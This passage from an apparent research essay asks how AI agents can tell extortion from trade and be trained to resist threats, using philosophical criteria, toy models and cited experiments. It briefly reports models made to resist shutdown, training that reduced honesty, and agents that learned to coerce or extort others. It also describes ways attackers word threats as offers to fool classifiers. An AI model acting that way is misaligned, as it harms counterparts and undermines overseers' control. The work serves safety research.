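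Baumann defines trade as a change in what both sides do that leaves each better off than some "default option". In extortion, one side threatens to leave the other worse off than the default unless the victim hands over money, time or some other resource. He admits that the default is vague, and suggests that it might be what the committer would do if it were simply maximising its own utility. Philosophers, who call the default the *baseline*, have argued about it for decades.

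### Worse off than what?

Under the baseline criterion, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the target worse off than it would otherwise have been. The philosopher Hillel Steiner turned this into a comparison of three values, which *Coercive Offers* sets out. Let *a* be how good things are for the target if it complies, *b* how good they are if it refuses, and *n* how good they would have been without any proposal:

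- offer: *a* > *b* = *n*
- threat: *n* > *a* > *b*
- mixture of the two, or "throffer": *a* > *n* > *b*

With the recipe, *a* is 9,000 and both *b* and *n* are 0, so Alice is making an offer. With the button, *n* is 10,000, so she is making a threat. An example of a throffer is "I'll pay you well to finish my job tonight, but if you don't, I'll wipe your database".

*Coercive Offers* objects that the formula leaves out bad offers, which the target would rather refuse. The entry on coercion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids this problem with a different rule, under which a proposal is a threat if the committer's action that the target likes less would leave the target worse off than the baseline. If a shop asks far too much for a loaf, the action the target likes less is the shop keeping the loaf. That is no worse than the baseline, so the proposal is an offer. The rule counts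 throffers, which combine a threat with an offer, as threats.

All of this depends on the baseline, *n*, which Robert Nozick described in his 1969 essay "Coercion" as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that those words can refer to what usually happens (the predictive baseline) or to what ought to happen (the moral baseline). The two usually agree. For example, someone walking down the street both expects and has a right to keep her wallet without getting hurt.

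The predictive and moral baselines give different results in Nozick's best-known example. A slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer by the predictive baseline, because the slave would otherwise have been beaten as usual, but a threat by the moral baseline, because nobody should be beating him at all.

Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the target prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a drug supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 now also demands a disagreeable task. Morally, the supplier shouldn't sell the drug at all, but the addict prefers the usual sale to no sale, so this also counts as a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a handout on Nozick for an ethics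 course, objects that the supplier has only changed the terms of his offer, as a shop does when it raises the price of bread.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt tried to classify price rises by asking what would have happened if the committer had never intervened. Without the merchant, his customers would have no bread, so a higher price is just a poorer offer. But by the same test, a supplier who demands a crime in exchange for a life-saving drug is also making an offer. According to the companion handout on Frankfurt, he made an exception when the target depends on the committer for something essential and the committer asks an unfair price. This exception reintroduces moral judgement, because someone must decide which prices are unfair.

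Alan Wertheimer used the moral baseline from the start. On his account, a committer makes a threat if it proposes to leave someone worse off than they ought to be, which often means violating their rights. Employers who fire shirkers and utilities that cut off customers who don't pay are therefore not coercive, which is a sensible result. Michael Gorr's rival account always relies on the target's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Gorr's account would apparently count both the employers and the utilities as coercive, since people would prefer wages without work and free electricity.

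But the moral baseline can miss blackmail. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* describes someone who threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person joins a clinical trial. A criminal has no right to go unreported, so being reported wouldn't leave him worse off than he ought to be. Some philosophers therefore add that a threat can be illegitimate because it ties a legitimate act to an unrelated demand. In a similar case from Zimmerman, a donor threatens to stop giving money to a college unless it admits more women. Zimmerman considers the threat coercive even though the donor owes the college nothing.

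Sometimes there is no obvious baseline of either kind. In one example from *extortion and trade negotiations*, two people are bargaining over water and food, and both will die if they don't trade. If death is the baseline, even the harshest terms are an offer. But neither would let that happen, so perhaps the baseline is a trade that keeps both alive.

For AI agents, the point from which the baseline is measured may matter more than whether the baseline is predictive or moral. A ransomware attacker who has already encrypted the files can truthfully say that a victim who refuses to pay will be no worse off than it is now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Zimmerman's way of handling such cases with a destitute person on an island, where an employer offers her work for a pittance while preventing anyone from building a boat. The job is better than destitution, but Zimmerman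 compares it with what she could have if the employer weren't interfering, such as a boat to the mainland. For the ransomware victim, the corresponding baseline is having usable files.

### Does it help to have a reputation for paying?

Replying to a comment on his post about implicit extortion, Christiano suggested a criterion that doesn't need a default. He wrote that you are worse off if other people expect you to pay extorters, and better off if they expect you to pay trading partners. He added that one could take this as the definition.

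More precisely, let *V*(*e*) be the agent's average result when others believe it has probability *e* of complying with a certain kind of demand. The demand is extortion if *V* falls as *e* rises, and trade if *V* rises. In the earlier example, one committer offers 30 for a job that costs the agent 10, and the other threatens 30 of damage unless the agent pays 10. If each approaches only agents it expects to comply, an agent with a reputation for complying gains 20 from the first committer and loses 10 to the second.

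This criterion is closely related to the attraction term that standard training updates leave out, since both depend on how readiness to comply changes the number of demands. It therefore comes closer than the baseline to showing whether refusing would prevent any threats, which is what a developer needs to know. If an attacker threatens everyone alike, whatever he expects of them, *V* doesn't change with *e*, and the criterion puts him in the same class as bad weather, which refusing also does nothing to prevent.

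How the criterion classifies a deal can depend on what others expect. Suppose a hamburger costs $3 to make and is worth $8 to a customer. If the seller expects her to pay up to $5, he charges $5 and she gains $3. If he expects her to pay up to $8, he may charge $8, and she gains nothing. She benefits from being known to pay up to $5 but is worse off if she is known to pay up to $8, so the criterion treats the last $3 of the price rather like extortion, although the seller has only bargained hard.

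It also matters whose outcomes we count. Baumann considers laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. He says the punishment is technically extortion for an egoist who would never help by default. But most people benefit from such a law, which is why they regard it as legitimate. He suggests that we might judge a practice by whether it helps or harms the average agent, which could give a different answer from asking how it affects one target.

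### Would the committer do it anyway?

A third approach is to look at motive. By this criterion, a commitment is a threat if the committer wouldn't do the harmful thing if doing so couldn't influence the target. Alice wouldn't spend $500 to ruin Bob if this could never get her any money, so she is making a threat. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* distinguishes "coercee-focused" accounts, which explain coercion by the change in the target's situation, from accounts that focus on the coercer. Grant Lamond's account focuses on the coercer and comes close to the motive criterion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, he looks for an attempt to apply pressure through an intention to deliberately set back the target's interests.

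Nozick used motive to distinguish threats from warnings. The handout on Nozick describes an employer who announces that the business will close if its workers vote for a union. If he would rather stay open, or doesn't care either way, and commits to closing to sway the vote, he is making a threat. If he would close anyway and says so only to inform the workers, he is giving a warning. It is harder to classify an employer who would close anyway but announces it to sway the vote. Nozick's reasoning suggests this is a warning, because the employer isn't closing to put pressure on anyone, though critics may reply that he made the announcement to do so.

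Motive can also distinguish a threat from an offer when the two look identical to the target. Suppose a neighbour plays loud music every night and will turn it down for $10. He is extorting people if he plays it so that they will pay him to stop, but if he plays it because he loves it, he is asking to be compensated for giving something up. Gorr's account doesn't make this distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he would count it as coercion if Smith offered to change his TV habits in return for a fee from Jones, provided that Jones disliked them enough.

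Motives can be mixed, though. In another example from *extortion and trade negotiations*, a photographer sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them. He may have caught them by accident while photographing someone else, or he may hang around places where such couples meet.

The criterion can also miss real threats. A thief who demands $10 to delete stolen customer data, but could sell it for $8, would sell it anyway if he weren't paid, so the criterion doesn't count his demand as a threat. Conversely, it can count a software company's refusal to give a free copy to someone who would never buy one as a threat, because the company gains nothing from that refusal itself but might still refuse so that others keep paying. Saying that withholding a copy harms no one already assumes a baseline for measuring harm.

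If a commitment is automated, we also have to ask about the motive for setting it up. The blackmailer who wrote a program to publish a secret has no further choice once it is running, so her motive is her reason for starting it.

### The same seven cases under each criterion

The commenter debating Christiano doubted that there was a clear line between threats and offers, and listed three demands: $5 for a hamburger, $60 not to put a lock on someone's storage unit, and a daily tip to avoid a carelessly made latte. The commenter added that choosing whether to carry an umbrella is the same kind of decision.

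The table below applies the criteria to these cases and three others. The verdicts depend on details, so assume the following:

- A stranger with no claim on the storage unit makes the demand.
- Customers at the café who don't tip always get careless coffee, although the menu price should cover a good one. If nobody tipped, the barista would save herself the effort with everyone. Good coffee is worth more to the customer than the tip.
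- The strikers' contract has run out, so they have every right to stop work. They lose wages while on strike, and an employer who gives in faces more strikes.
- A builder has agreed that software will destroy his deposit if he finishes late.
- A city fines drivers for parking in a fire lane, and collecting a fine costs more than it brings in. The city wouldn't bother fining a driver it expected to ignore the fine.

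| | Predictive baseline | Moral baseline | Reputation for complying | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburger withheld until payment | Not a threat | Not a threat | Not a threat | Not a threat |
| Lock on a storage unit | Threat | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Careless coffee without a tip | Not a threat | Threat | Not a threat | Not a threat |
| Strike for higher pay | Threat | Not a threat | Threat | Threat |
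| Builder's deposit | Not a threat | Not a threat | Not a threat | Threat |
| Parking fine | Not a threat | Not a threat | Threat | Threat |
| Rain on people without umbrellas | Not a threat | Not a threat | Not a threat | Not a threat |

The criteria agree on only three of the seven cases, and small changes to those three could end that agreement. Suppose the person threatening to lock the storage unit is its landlord, who is owed $60 in rent. The tenant has no moral claim to free storage, and a reputation for paying rent helps him find somewhere to store his things, so two of the four verdicts change.

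A test based on motive can depend on something that makes no difference to the target. In the builder's case, the client gains nothing when the software destroys the deposit, so the penalty exists only to influence the builder. If the money went to the client instead, she would have a reason to take it anyway, and the test would classify the penalty differently, even though the builder would lose the same amount. A reputation for responding to penalties helps him in both versions, because clients are more willing to hire someone they expect to finish on time.

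In the parking fine example, a driver who wants to use the fire lane would be better off if the city expected him to ignore fines, but drivers in general may well be better off with clear fire lanes. Baumann classes punishment for harmful or uncooperative behaviour as retaliation, and thinks people accept it because its existence can benefit most of them. Hammond and colleagues also allow that threats can be desirable for deterring socially harmful behaviour, but warn that making them through AI agents takes humans out of the loop.

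The commenter had a point about the rain, since a plain reinforcement learner treats carrying an umbrella and paying a ransom alike. Frankfurt compared a man who avoids a road because someone on the hillside will start an avalanche if he takes it with a man who avoids it because he can see that natural conditions will cause one. According to the handout on Frankfurt, he thought both men act equally freely. But the person on the hillside might not threaten a traveller who would ignore him. Christiano likewise replied to the commenter that a threat, unlike rain, happens because someone expects you to respond to it.

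Every column of the table includes at least one demand that an agent shouldn't refuse. An agent using the motive criterion would ignore parking fines, and an employer's agent using the predictive baseline would refuse to negotiate with strikers. A developer could combine two criteria and count a demand as extortion only if both refusing it would leave the target worse off than it ought to be (the moral baseline) and a reputation for complying would hurt the target. In the table, only the lock on the storage unit meets both conditions. But the combined rule would miss blackmail over a real crime, because the moral baseline doesn't count that as a threat.

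### What a labeller can see

A developer might want to train on conversations that human labellers or an automatic classifier have marked as containing a threat or an offer. To apply the baseline, a labeller has to know what would have happened without the proposal, what the parties owed each other, and whether the committer created the problem it is offering to solve. Judging motive requires knowing what the committer would lose by carrying out the harm and whether it would gain anything else by it. The reputation criterion requires knowing how the committer chooses its targets.

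Each side's other options matter too. Zimmerman calls a price rise merely unattractive if the customer can get a better price elsewhere, and Kiener notes that people may have alternatives to giving in, such as claiming compensation afterwards.

A transcript contains little of the information needed to tell a threat from an offer. It records the demand, the stated consequence, and any contract someone has pasted in. It usually doesn't show who broke a server that the committer is offering to repair, and it can't show whether the committer would have approached an agent that never pays.

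Developers who write their own simulated committers could apply Christiano's criterion directly. They would run each scenario twice, once with a committer that expects the agent to comply and once with one that expects it to refuse, and compare the agent's results. But the agent sees only the transcript, so if two identical messages carry opposite labels because of facts hidden from it, it can't learn to respond correctly to both.

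The severity and credibility of a threat are sometimes easier to judge from its wording. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a language model always to give in to highly effective threats and never to ineffective ones. In its examples of ineffective threats, a protester tells a manufacturer to stop making a product or she will stop watering her houseplants, and a child tells a parent to repay $10 or go without television for a month. The prompt tells the model how to act rather than how to label messages, but labels based on severity and credibility would put a serious ransom demand and a serious electricity bill in the same class.

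Zimmerman proposes a similar measure of pressure, under which a proposal is coercive only if complying is considerably better for the target than refusing and suffering the consequence. He isn't sure whether it is coercive to demand $199 by threatening to throw ink on a $200 blazer, where complying saves the target only $1. This measure too can give the same result for a plumber's bill as for a ransom demand.

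### Threats that read like offers

A committer who knows how threats are told from offers can word a threat to look like an offer or a warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a pharmaceutical company. An attacker might offer an agent "protection" for $60 a month without mentioning that the protection is from himself. He could also encrypt the files before making contact, then offer to sell a recovery service. Or he could phrase the threat as a warning that companies which don't upgrade tend to have outages.

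Actions can also disguise a threat. Nozick's slave owner has beaten the slave regularly, which makes his proposal look like an offer. Similarly, an attacker could take down an agent's server every day for a week and then offer a day without an attack for $10. A classifier that predicts what would happen next from the recent past would classify this as an offer. The moral baseline is harder to shift this way, because repeating an attack doesn't make it legitimate. A data thief can get around the motive criterion by finding a buyer before contacting the victim, and then truthfully saying that he will sell the data unless she outbids the buyer.

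Honest parties can sound threatening too. "Pay by Friday or we will disconnect you" is a normal message from a utility, but a classifier that relies on tone might label it a threat and label the attacker's polite recovery service an offer.

### The cost of a wrong label

Suppose an agent can't tell real bills from extortion. In both cases, paying costs 10 and refusing leads to 30 in damage. Real bills arrive whatever the agent's policy is, but extortionists only approach agents they think will pay. An agent that refuses a real bill loses 20 more than it had to, and one that pays an extortionist loses 10.

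Suppose an agent that always pays gets 100 demands, 20 of which are extortion, and pays 10 for each, or 1,000 in total. If it always refused, the extortion would stop, but refusing the 80 real bills would cost it 30 each, or 2,400 in total. At these costs, refusing everything is cheaper only if more than two thirds of the demands are extortion.

Labelling errors can train an agent to respond wrongly. If the developer adds a bonus of 25 for refusing anything labelled "threat", then refusing a repair bill mislabelled as a threat scores −5 and paying it scores −10, so the agent learns to refuse and let the house flood. If a labeller marks a threat as an offer, refusing it earns no bonus, and the agent learns to pay, as it would have without any labels.

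Extortionists can search for a classifier's mistakes, much as the opponent in Wang and colleagues' paper searched for profitable messages. Others could then copy any wording that worked. Even if the classifier mislabels only one threat in a hundred, that one may become the threat the agent receives most often. The numbers above, which make a mislabelled bill look twice as costly as a mislabelled threat, don't account for this.

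## Is it enough to leave threats out of training?

Rewarding refusal is risky when the labels are unreliable. A developer could avoid that risk by leaving threats out of training. The agent would still train on offers, contracts and predictors that reward cooperation, but not in any environment where complying means giving in to a threat.

Training on offers already happens. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) built a bargaining simulator that can be used to train language models by reinforcement learning. The simulator keeps binding offers separate from free-text messages. A model could presumably make empty threats in its messages, but it could not bind itself to harming its partner.

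The case for leaving threats out of training is fairly strong. The agent is never rewarded for paying an extortionist, and the developer doesn't have to design a refusal rule or set the size of a bonus. Some labelling mistakes also do less harm. If the developer removes a real bill by mistake, the agent loses one training example, whereas a refusal bonus would have taught it not to pay. But if the developer misses a threat, the agent still learns to pay it.

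### Two rules that fit every offer

In Steiner's notation, *a* is the agent's result if it complies, *b* if it refuses, and *n* without any proposal. In an offer, *b* = *n*, and in a threat, *n* > *a* > *b*. An agent that trains on offers could learn either of these rules:

- *Gap rule:* comply when complying leaves me better off than not complying (*a* > *b*).
- *Benefit rule:* comply when I am offered a benefit (*a* > *n*).

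| | *a* | *b* | *n* | Gap rule | Benefit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good offer | 20 | 0 | 0 | Complies | Complies |
| Bad offer | −5 | 0 | 0 | Declines | Declines |
| Threat | −10 | −30 | 0 | Pays | Refuses |
| Repair bill, counting from after the pipe burst | −10 | −30 | −30 | Pays | Pays |
| Repair bill, counting from before the pipe burst | −10 | −30 | 0 | Pays | Refuses |

The rules agree on every offer, because *b* and *n* are then equal, so adding more offers, however varied, can't separate them. They disagree on every threat, because *a* is then above *b* but below *n*. If the threatened harm is smaller than the payment, the demand doesn't count as a threat under this definition, and both rules refuse it.

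The gap rule may well be easier to learn because it doesn't require choosing a baseline. An agent using the benefit rule has to measure benefits from after the pipe burst when it deals with a plumber, but from before the attack when someone has encrypted its files. Also, *a* and *b* are usually fairly clear from a message, while *n* is rarely given.

Training on offers could even turn an agent that refuses threats into one that pays. Suppose a very simple agent gives each proposal a score,

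score = *A* × *a* + *B* × *b* + *N* × *n*

and is more likely to comply the higher the score, with even odds at zero. The weights *A*, *B* and *N* are 1, −1 and 0 under the gap rule, and 1, 0 and −1 under the benefit rule. A policy gradient update changes each weight in proportion to the number it multiplies. Because *b* and *n* are equal in every offer, *B* and *N* always change by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes.

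Say the agent starts with the benefit rule. The threat in the table scores −10, so the agent usually refuses it. Training on offers then makes the agent more decisive, because it earns more by accepting good offers and declining bad ones more reliably. Suppose *A* rises to 5. To keep judging offers correctly, *B* and *N* must add up to −5. They still differ by 1, so they are now −2 and −3. The threat now scores 5 × (−10) − 2 × (−30) − 3 × 0 = 10, so the agent usually pays, even though its training included no threats.

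A language model is far more complicated than this example. It processes the wording of a demand as well as the sums, and might treat threats separately from offers. But the example is a reason to doubt that removing threats from training leaves an agent's response to them unchanged.

### What a filter can't remove

To remove threats, the developer has to distinguish them from offers, and none of the usual criteria does this reliably. Removing every doubtful case would also take out strikes, late fees and contracts with penalties, which an agent has to handle in ordinary business. The builder's deposit, for instance, counts as a threat by the motive criterion, although it is the kind of binding contract the training is meant to include.

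Punishment can also arise between agents during training without any message to filter. The language models in Tran and Yu's market learned not to undercut a rival that only set prices, so a developer who looked for threats in the transcripts would have found none.

The prisoner's dilemma experiment by Weis and colleagues comes closest to testing whether it is enough to leave threats out of training. Their extortioner exploited an agent that had trained only against random fixed strategies, so the agent had probably met very few extortioners. This is good evidence that an agent can become extortable without training against extortioners. It is weaker evidence about ransom demands, because the target in that game could always avoid a loss.

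The developer also can't filter what the agent encounters after release. If the agent keeps learning from the results of its actions, real extortionists will supply the kind of examples that the developer removed, and the agent can learn to pay.

### How far does narrow training spread?

In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden doubts that the effects of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) will reliably carry over to unfamiliar situations. He is concerned with how AI systems would behave once people no longer fully control them, a situation developers can't easily put a model in beforehand. He also suspects that fine-tuning may produce only a "shallow" fix, limited to the kinds of cases a developer can test. He thinks a trait is somewhat more likely to carry over if the developer found it by comparing models with different architectures or pretraining data.

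If Finnveden is right, the habit of accepting offers might not carry over to threats at all, which would favour leaving threats out of training. But in that case, a developer who sees the agent refuse a few test threats would also have little assurance that it would refuse an unfamiliar one.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises other experiments on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples changes its behaviour well beyond the original task. The best-known case used insecure computer code. Researchers still don't know why the changes are so coherent.

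Offers aren't bad examples, so experiments with harmless-looking data are more relevant. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that would change a small language model in one of eight ways, such as making it resist shutdown or act as if it lived in the nineteenth century. They kept 6,575 sets, 72% of which had the intended side effect on all five other models they tried. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the sets correctly predicted a side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in 86%.

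None of the eight side effects was giving in to threats. The search also selected data for its side effects, so we can't infer from the results how often ordinary data has them. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. But Ye and colleagues also mention that, in commercial development, training on business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. Training on negotiation could plausibly have similar side effects.

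In one of their methods, a "teacher" model is instructed to have some trait and then answers ordinary prompts. The researchers delete every answer that mentions or hints at the trait, but another model trained on the remaining answers can still acquire it. This worked best for simple preferences, and nobody has tried it with a readiness to pay when threatened. Still, if a developer generated examples of good bargaining with a model that gives in to threats, deleting the threats might not stop a model trained on the rest from learning to give in.

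*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment structured much like training on offers and testing on threats. In the training examples, the user always proposed a correct solution to a problem, and the model learned to praise the user before solving it. Those examples fit both "praise users who are right" and "praise users". The researchers then tested the model with users who proposed wrong solutions and counted how often it confirmed those solutions.

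How often the model confirmed wrong solutions depended partly on the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. After training with a playful persona, the model confirmed wrong solutions 26 percentage points more often with that persona's prompt than with other prompts. This suggests the praise had carried over to users who were wrong, though the persona itself may explain some of the difference. When the researchers first trained the playful persona to answer like the model's default one, the difference fell to 5.6 points, which they interpret as the habit spreading to other prompts.

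Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern across 120 fine-tuned models and four behaviours. A habit learned under a prompt close to the default persona tended to appear everywhere, while one learned under a more distant persona tended to appear only under that persona. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that how far a persona spreads also depends on which layers of the network a developer fine-tunes.

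Developers may be able to limit this spread. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing a reference persona, which cut cheating on coding tasks from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested. But the penalty confines a habit to the context where the model learned it. A trading agent that learned to comply while trading would also face threats while trading, so the penalty wouldn't protect it.

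### What models do before any such training

Even if training on offers didn't affect how the agent responds to threats, leaving threats out would only preserve whatever response the agent already had. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* reports that models responded very differently to threats in preliminary tests. Some tended never to give in, while others gave in even to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas. Strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

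The researchers suggest that the models' pretraining data contained very few pointless threats. If a character in a story demands $100 and threatens to bake nine loaves of extremely salty bread otherwise, the other character probably has some reason to want to prevent it. A model that predicts text might reasonably predict that the threat will work. Neither the gap rule nor the benefit rule would lead an agent to pay in this case, so these models were doing something else, perhaps treating any conditional demand as serious.

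The main experiments in that paper used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, models from 2023 and 2024. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer models respond when another agent threatens them. The targets were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini, and the other agent had tools that could impose penalties within the simulation.

In some of the tests, the targets had to approve or reject requests under a written policy. Telling the other agent to use coercion raised the approval rate by only about 6 percentage points. When the targets rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and said it had no bearing on their decision 77% of the time. When they approved a request after a threat, they never gave the threat as a reason. Smith and colleagues suggest that the other agent's arguments may have persuaded these targets or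 given them a way to concede without appearing to back down.

Coercion worked much better between equals. Two agents had to agree on a meeting time for their users, and an agent told to coerce got its preferred time in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when told to negotiate fairly. Another 44.7% of runs ended without a meeting, though that figure may be too high because these negotiations had a shorter limit. Agents told only to persuade got their preferred time in 36.3% of runs, so hard bargaining probably explains part of the effect.

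The two settings may differ because a reviewer with a written policy has a clear reason to ignore a threat, while a scheduling agent is supposed to make concessions. A purchasing agent that gets a ransom demand seems closer to the scheduling agent, so the reviewers' refusals offer only limited reassurance. An agent's default response to threats may also change during training that contains none, as Kimi K2.6's views on decision theory did when it trained against copies of itself.

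### An experiment that would settle it

Nobody seems to have published the obvious test, which is to train a model only on offers and then see how it responds to matched threats. Bergemann and colleagues' simulator would be a reasonable place to start. The training should include bad offers, so that the model can't succeed by accepting everything, and its starting position should vary, so that refusing doesn't always leave it at zero.

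Each test threat should have the same gap between complying and refusing as one of the test offers, and wording as similar as possible. The surrogate-goal researchers have already written 101 scenarios that pair a real threat with a pointless one, and those would help to separate three rules the model might have learned:

| Test | Gap rule | Benefit rule | Give in to any demand |
|---|---|---|---|
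| Good offer | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Bad offer | Declines | Declines | Complies |
| Real threat | Pays | Refuses | Pays |
| Pointless threat | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

Because models start with such different tendencies, the researchers would have to test each one before and after training. They would also need two comparison groups, one given the same amount of reinforcement learning on tasks without another party, such as mathematics, and one trained on both offers and threats. Another group could train on offers and repair bills, to test whether learning to limit ordinary losses makes a model more willing to pay extortionists.

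The test prompts shouldn't include instructions on how to treat threats. The surrogate-goal researchers added such instructions because they needed models that gave in to some threats and not others, but here they could hide the effect of training. The researchers should also repeat the training several times and vary the system prompt, given what Ye and Zhao and their colleagues found. The experiment would also need many runs, because with 100 runs per condition for each scenario, Smith and colleagues could reliably detect only effects of roughly 13 to 25 percentage points or more.

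If the model paid in response to real threats more often after training on offers, and the comparison group that trained on mathematics did not, leaving threats out would have failed for that model. If payments rose as much as in the group that also trained on threats, leaving them out would have achieved nothing. If payments didn't rise, leaving threats out would look much safer, at least for threats like those in the test and for an agent that stops learning once it is released.

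## Can an agent be trained to refuse extortion, and what does refusal cost?

A developer has two ways to train an agent to refuse threats. The simpler one is to include labeled threats in training and reward the agent for refusing them. The other is to train the agent against simulated threateners that choose their targets based on what they know of each target's policy. An agent that refuses then receives fewer threats and so earns more reward.

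### Rewarding refusal in labelled cases

An extortionist can outweigh any fixed bonus for refusing by threatening more damage. A developer can avoid this by leaving the threatened damage out of the reward whenever the label is "threat". Refusing a demand for 10 then scores 0 and paying it scores −10, however bad the damage would be. But the agent then gets no reward for limiting the damage, for example by restoring a backup, unless the developer rewards that separately.

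The training must also include examples of bills, fines and tough offers that the agent should accept, or it may learn to refuse every demand that comes with a consequence. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* gives an idea of the work involved, although its researchers didn't train models to refuse. Besides their 101 threat scenarios, they wrote situations without threats and ran standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and truthfulness to check for side effects. Fine-tuning and simple prompting had strong side effects in some of these checks. The method with the fewest side effects first used a separate prompt to detect the relevant threats, and the model handled everything else as before. A developer could add a refusal rule to a detector of that kind without retraining the agent.

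Either way, the agent refuses only the demands that the labels or the detector identify as extortion, and both are sometimes wrong. It also refuses threateners who ignore its policy, even when giving in would leave it better off.

### Letting refusal earn its reward

Training against threateners that react to the agent's policy needs no labels, but the simulation has to meet more conditions. The threatener has to be able to find out the agent's policy, gain from payment, lose by carrying out its threat, and stop when threats are no longer profitable. The agent's score has to include what happens after the threatener reacts, because an update that treats threats as fixed pushes the agent towards paying. The simulation also has to include costs that arrive whatever the agent does, such as burst pipes and electricity bills, because otherwise the best policy would be to refuse everything.

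Even if refusing makes threats rarer, the agent may need many rounds to benefit. Suppose the agent loses 10 each time it pays and an average of 30 each time it refuses a threat. A threat is certain in the first round, and its probability then falls by a tenth each round as long as the agent keeps refusing. After *n* rounds, an agent that always refuses has lost 300 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) on average, while one that always pays has lost 10*n*. The refuser is ahead only from round 29 onwards, so training episodes of 20 rounds would still teach the agent to pay.

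Meulemans and colleagues trained their learning-aware agents to plan far ahead, but the agents used this ability to extort others. A developer who used the method to teach refusal would also have to keep the agent from learning to make threats, perhaps by giving it no way to make them during training.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind of training on a language-model agent.

### How often can an agent pay and still deter?

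An agent doesn't have to refuse every time. Suppose a threatener gains *g* when the target pays and loses *k* when it carries out the threat, and the target pays with probability *p*. The threatener's average result is

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *k*

The threatener profits on average only if *p* > *k*/(*g* + *k*), which is one third when *g* = 10 and *k* = 5, as in the earlier example. An agent that pays three times in ten still deters threats, because the threatener loses 0.5 on average. A few threats will probably arrive anyway, and paying at that rate cuts the agent's average loss from each one from 30 to 24.

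| Gain if the target pays (*g*) | Cost of carrying out the threat (*k*) | Threatening is profitable above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 83% |
| 10 | 5 | 33% |
| 50 | 5 | 9% |
| 10 | 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

The condition doesn't include the damage to the target, so extortionists have reason to look for threats they would lose little by carrying out but that would badly harm the target, such as leaking a stolen file. When *k* is near zero, an agent deters threats only if it almost never pays. When *k* is exactly zero, a threatener loses nothing even against an agent that never pays, and might threaten it out of spite. The effort of making the threat can also deter. If that effort is equivalent to a loss of *m*, the threshold becomes (*k* + *m*)/(*g* + *k*), which is 10% for *k* = 0, *m* = 1 and *g* = 10. Automating blackmail would presumably reduce *m* too.

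A threatener may also profit from its reputation. If carrying out a threat frightens other targets into paying an extra *r* in total, its net cost is only *k* − *r*. With *k* = 5 and *r* = 4, the threshold falls from 33% to 9%. With *r* = 6 there is no threshold, because the threatener profits from carrying out the threat even against an agent that never pays. *r* can easily be that large. For example, if one carried-out threat makes each of 20 other targets 5 percentage points more likely to pay 10, *r* is 10. The extra money comes entirely from targets who might pay, so a refusal policy works much better if many agents share it.

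Mikhail Samin's post *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* discusses a rule from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that applies the same idea to bargaining. Two people have $10 to divide. One proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer averages slightly less than the $5 a fair offer would have earned. If the offer is $1, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9. The responder still gets something from most unfair offers without making them more profitable than a fair one.

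To use the rule, an agent must know what the other side stands to gain and lose. If an agent believes that *k* is 5 and pays 30% of the time, but *k* is really 1, the threatener makes 2.3 per threat on average. When an agent knows nothing about the other side's payoffs, Samin advises it not to give in.

Commenters on Samin's post pointed out another weakness, that a proposer can make a second offer. Samin agreed that even a responder who ignores further unfair offers is exploitable. The proposer can ask for $9, get it about half the time, and otherwise propose an even split, for an average of $7. He suggested rejecting the first offer from anyone who might make another, and explaining the rule to them. One commenter replied that people sometimes have honest reasons to improve an offer, such as new information about what the goods are worth, and that the responder often can't tell whether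 they do.

An extortionist can also repeat a demand. If an agent decides afresh each time and pays 30% of the time, an extortionist who asks up to three times before doing any damage gets paid 66% of the time. To prevent this, the agent has to make one random choice per threat and stick to it, and copies of the agent that work for the same owner have to share that choice.

### Strategies that make an extortioner give way

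Mathematical work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows which kinds of resistance work against extortioners. Press and Dyson fixed the extortioner's strategy and let the target adapt, and the target did best by complying. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) instead fixed the target's strategy and let the extortioner choose χ, its own gain relative to mutual defection divided by the target's. They call a target *unbending* if the extortioner's score falls whenever it raises χ. An extortioner that wants the highest score will then lower χ towards 1, where both players gain equally.

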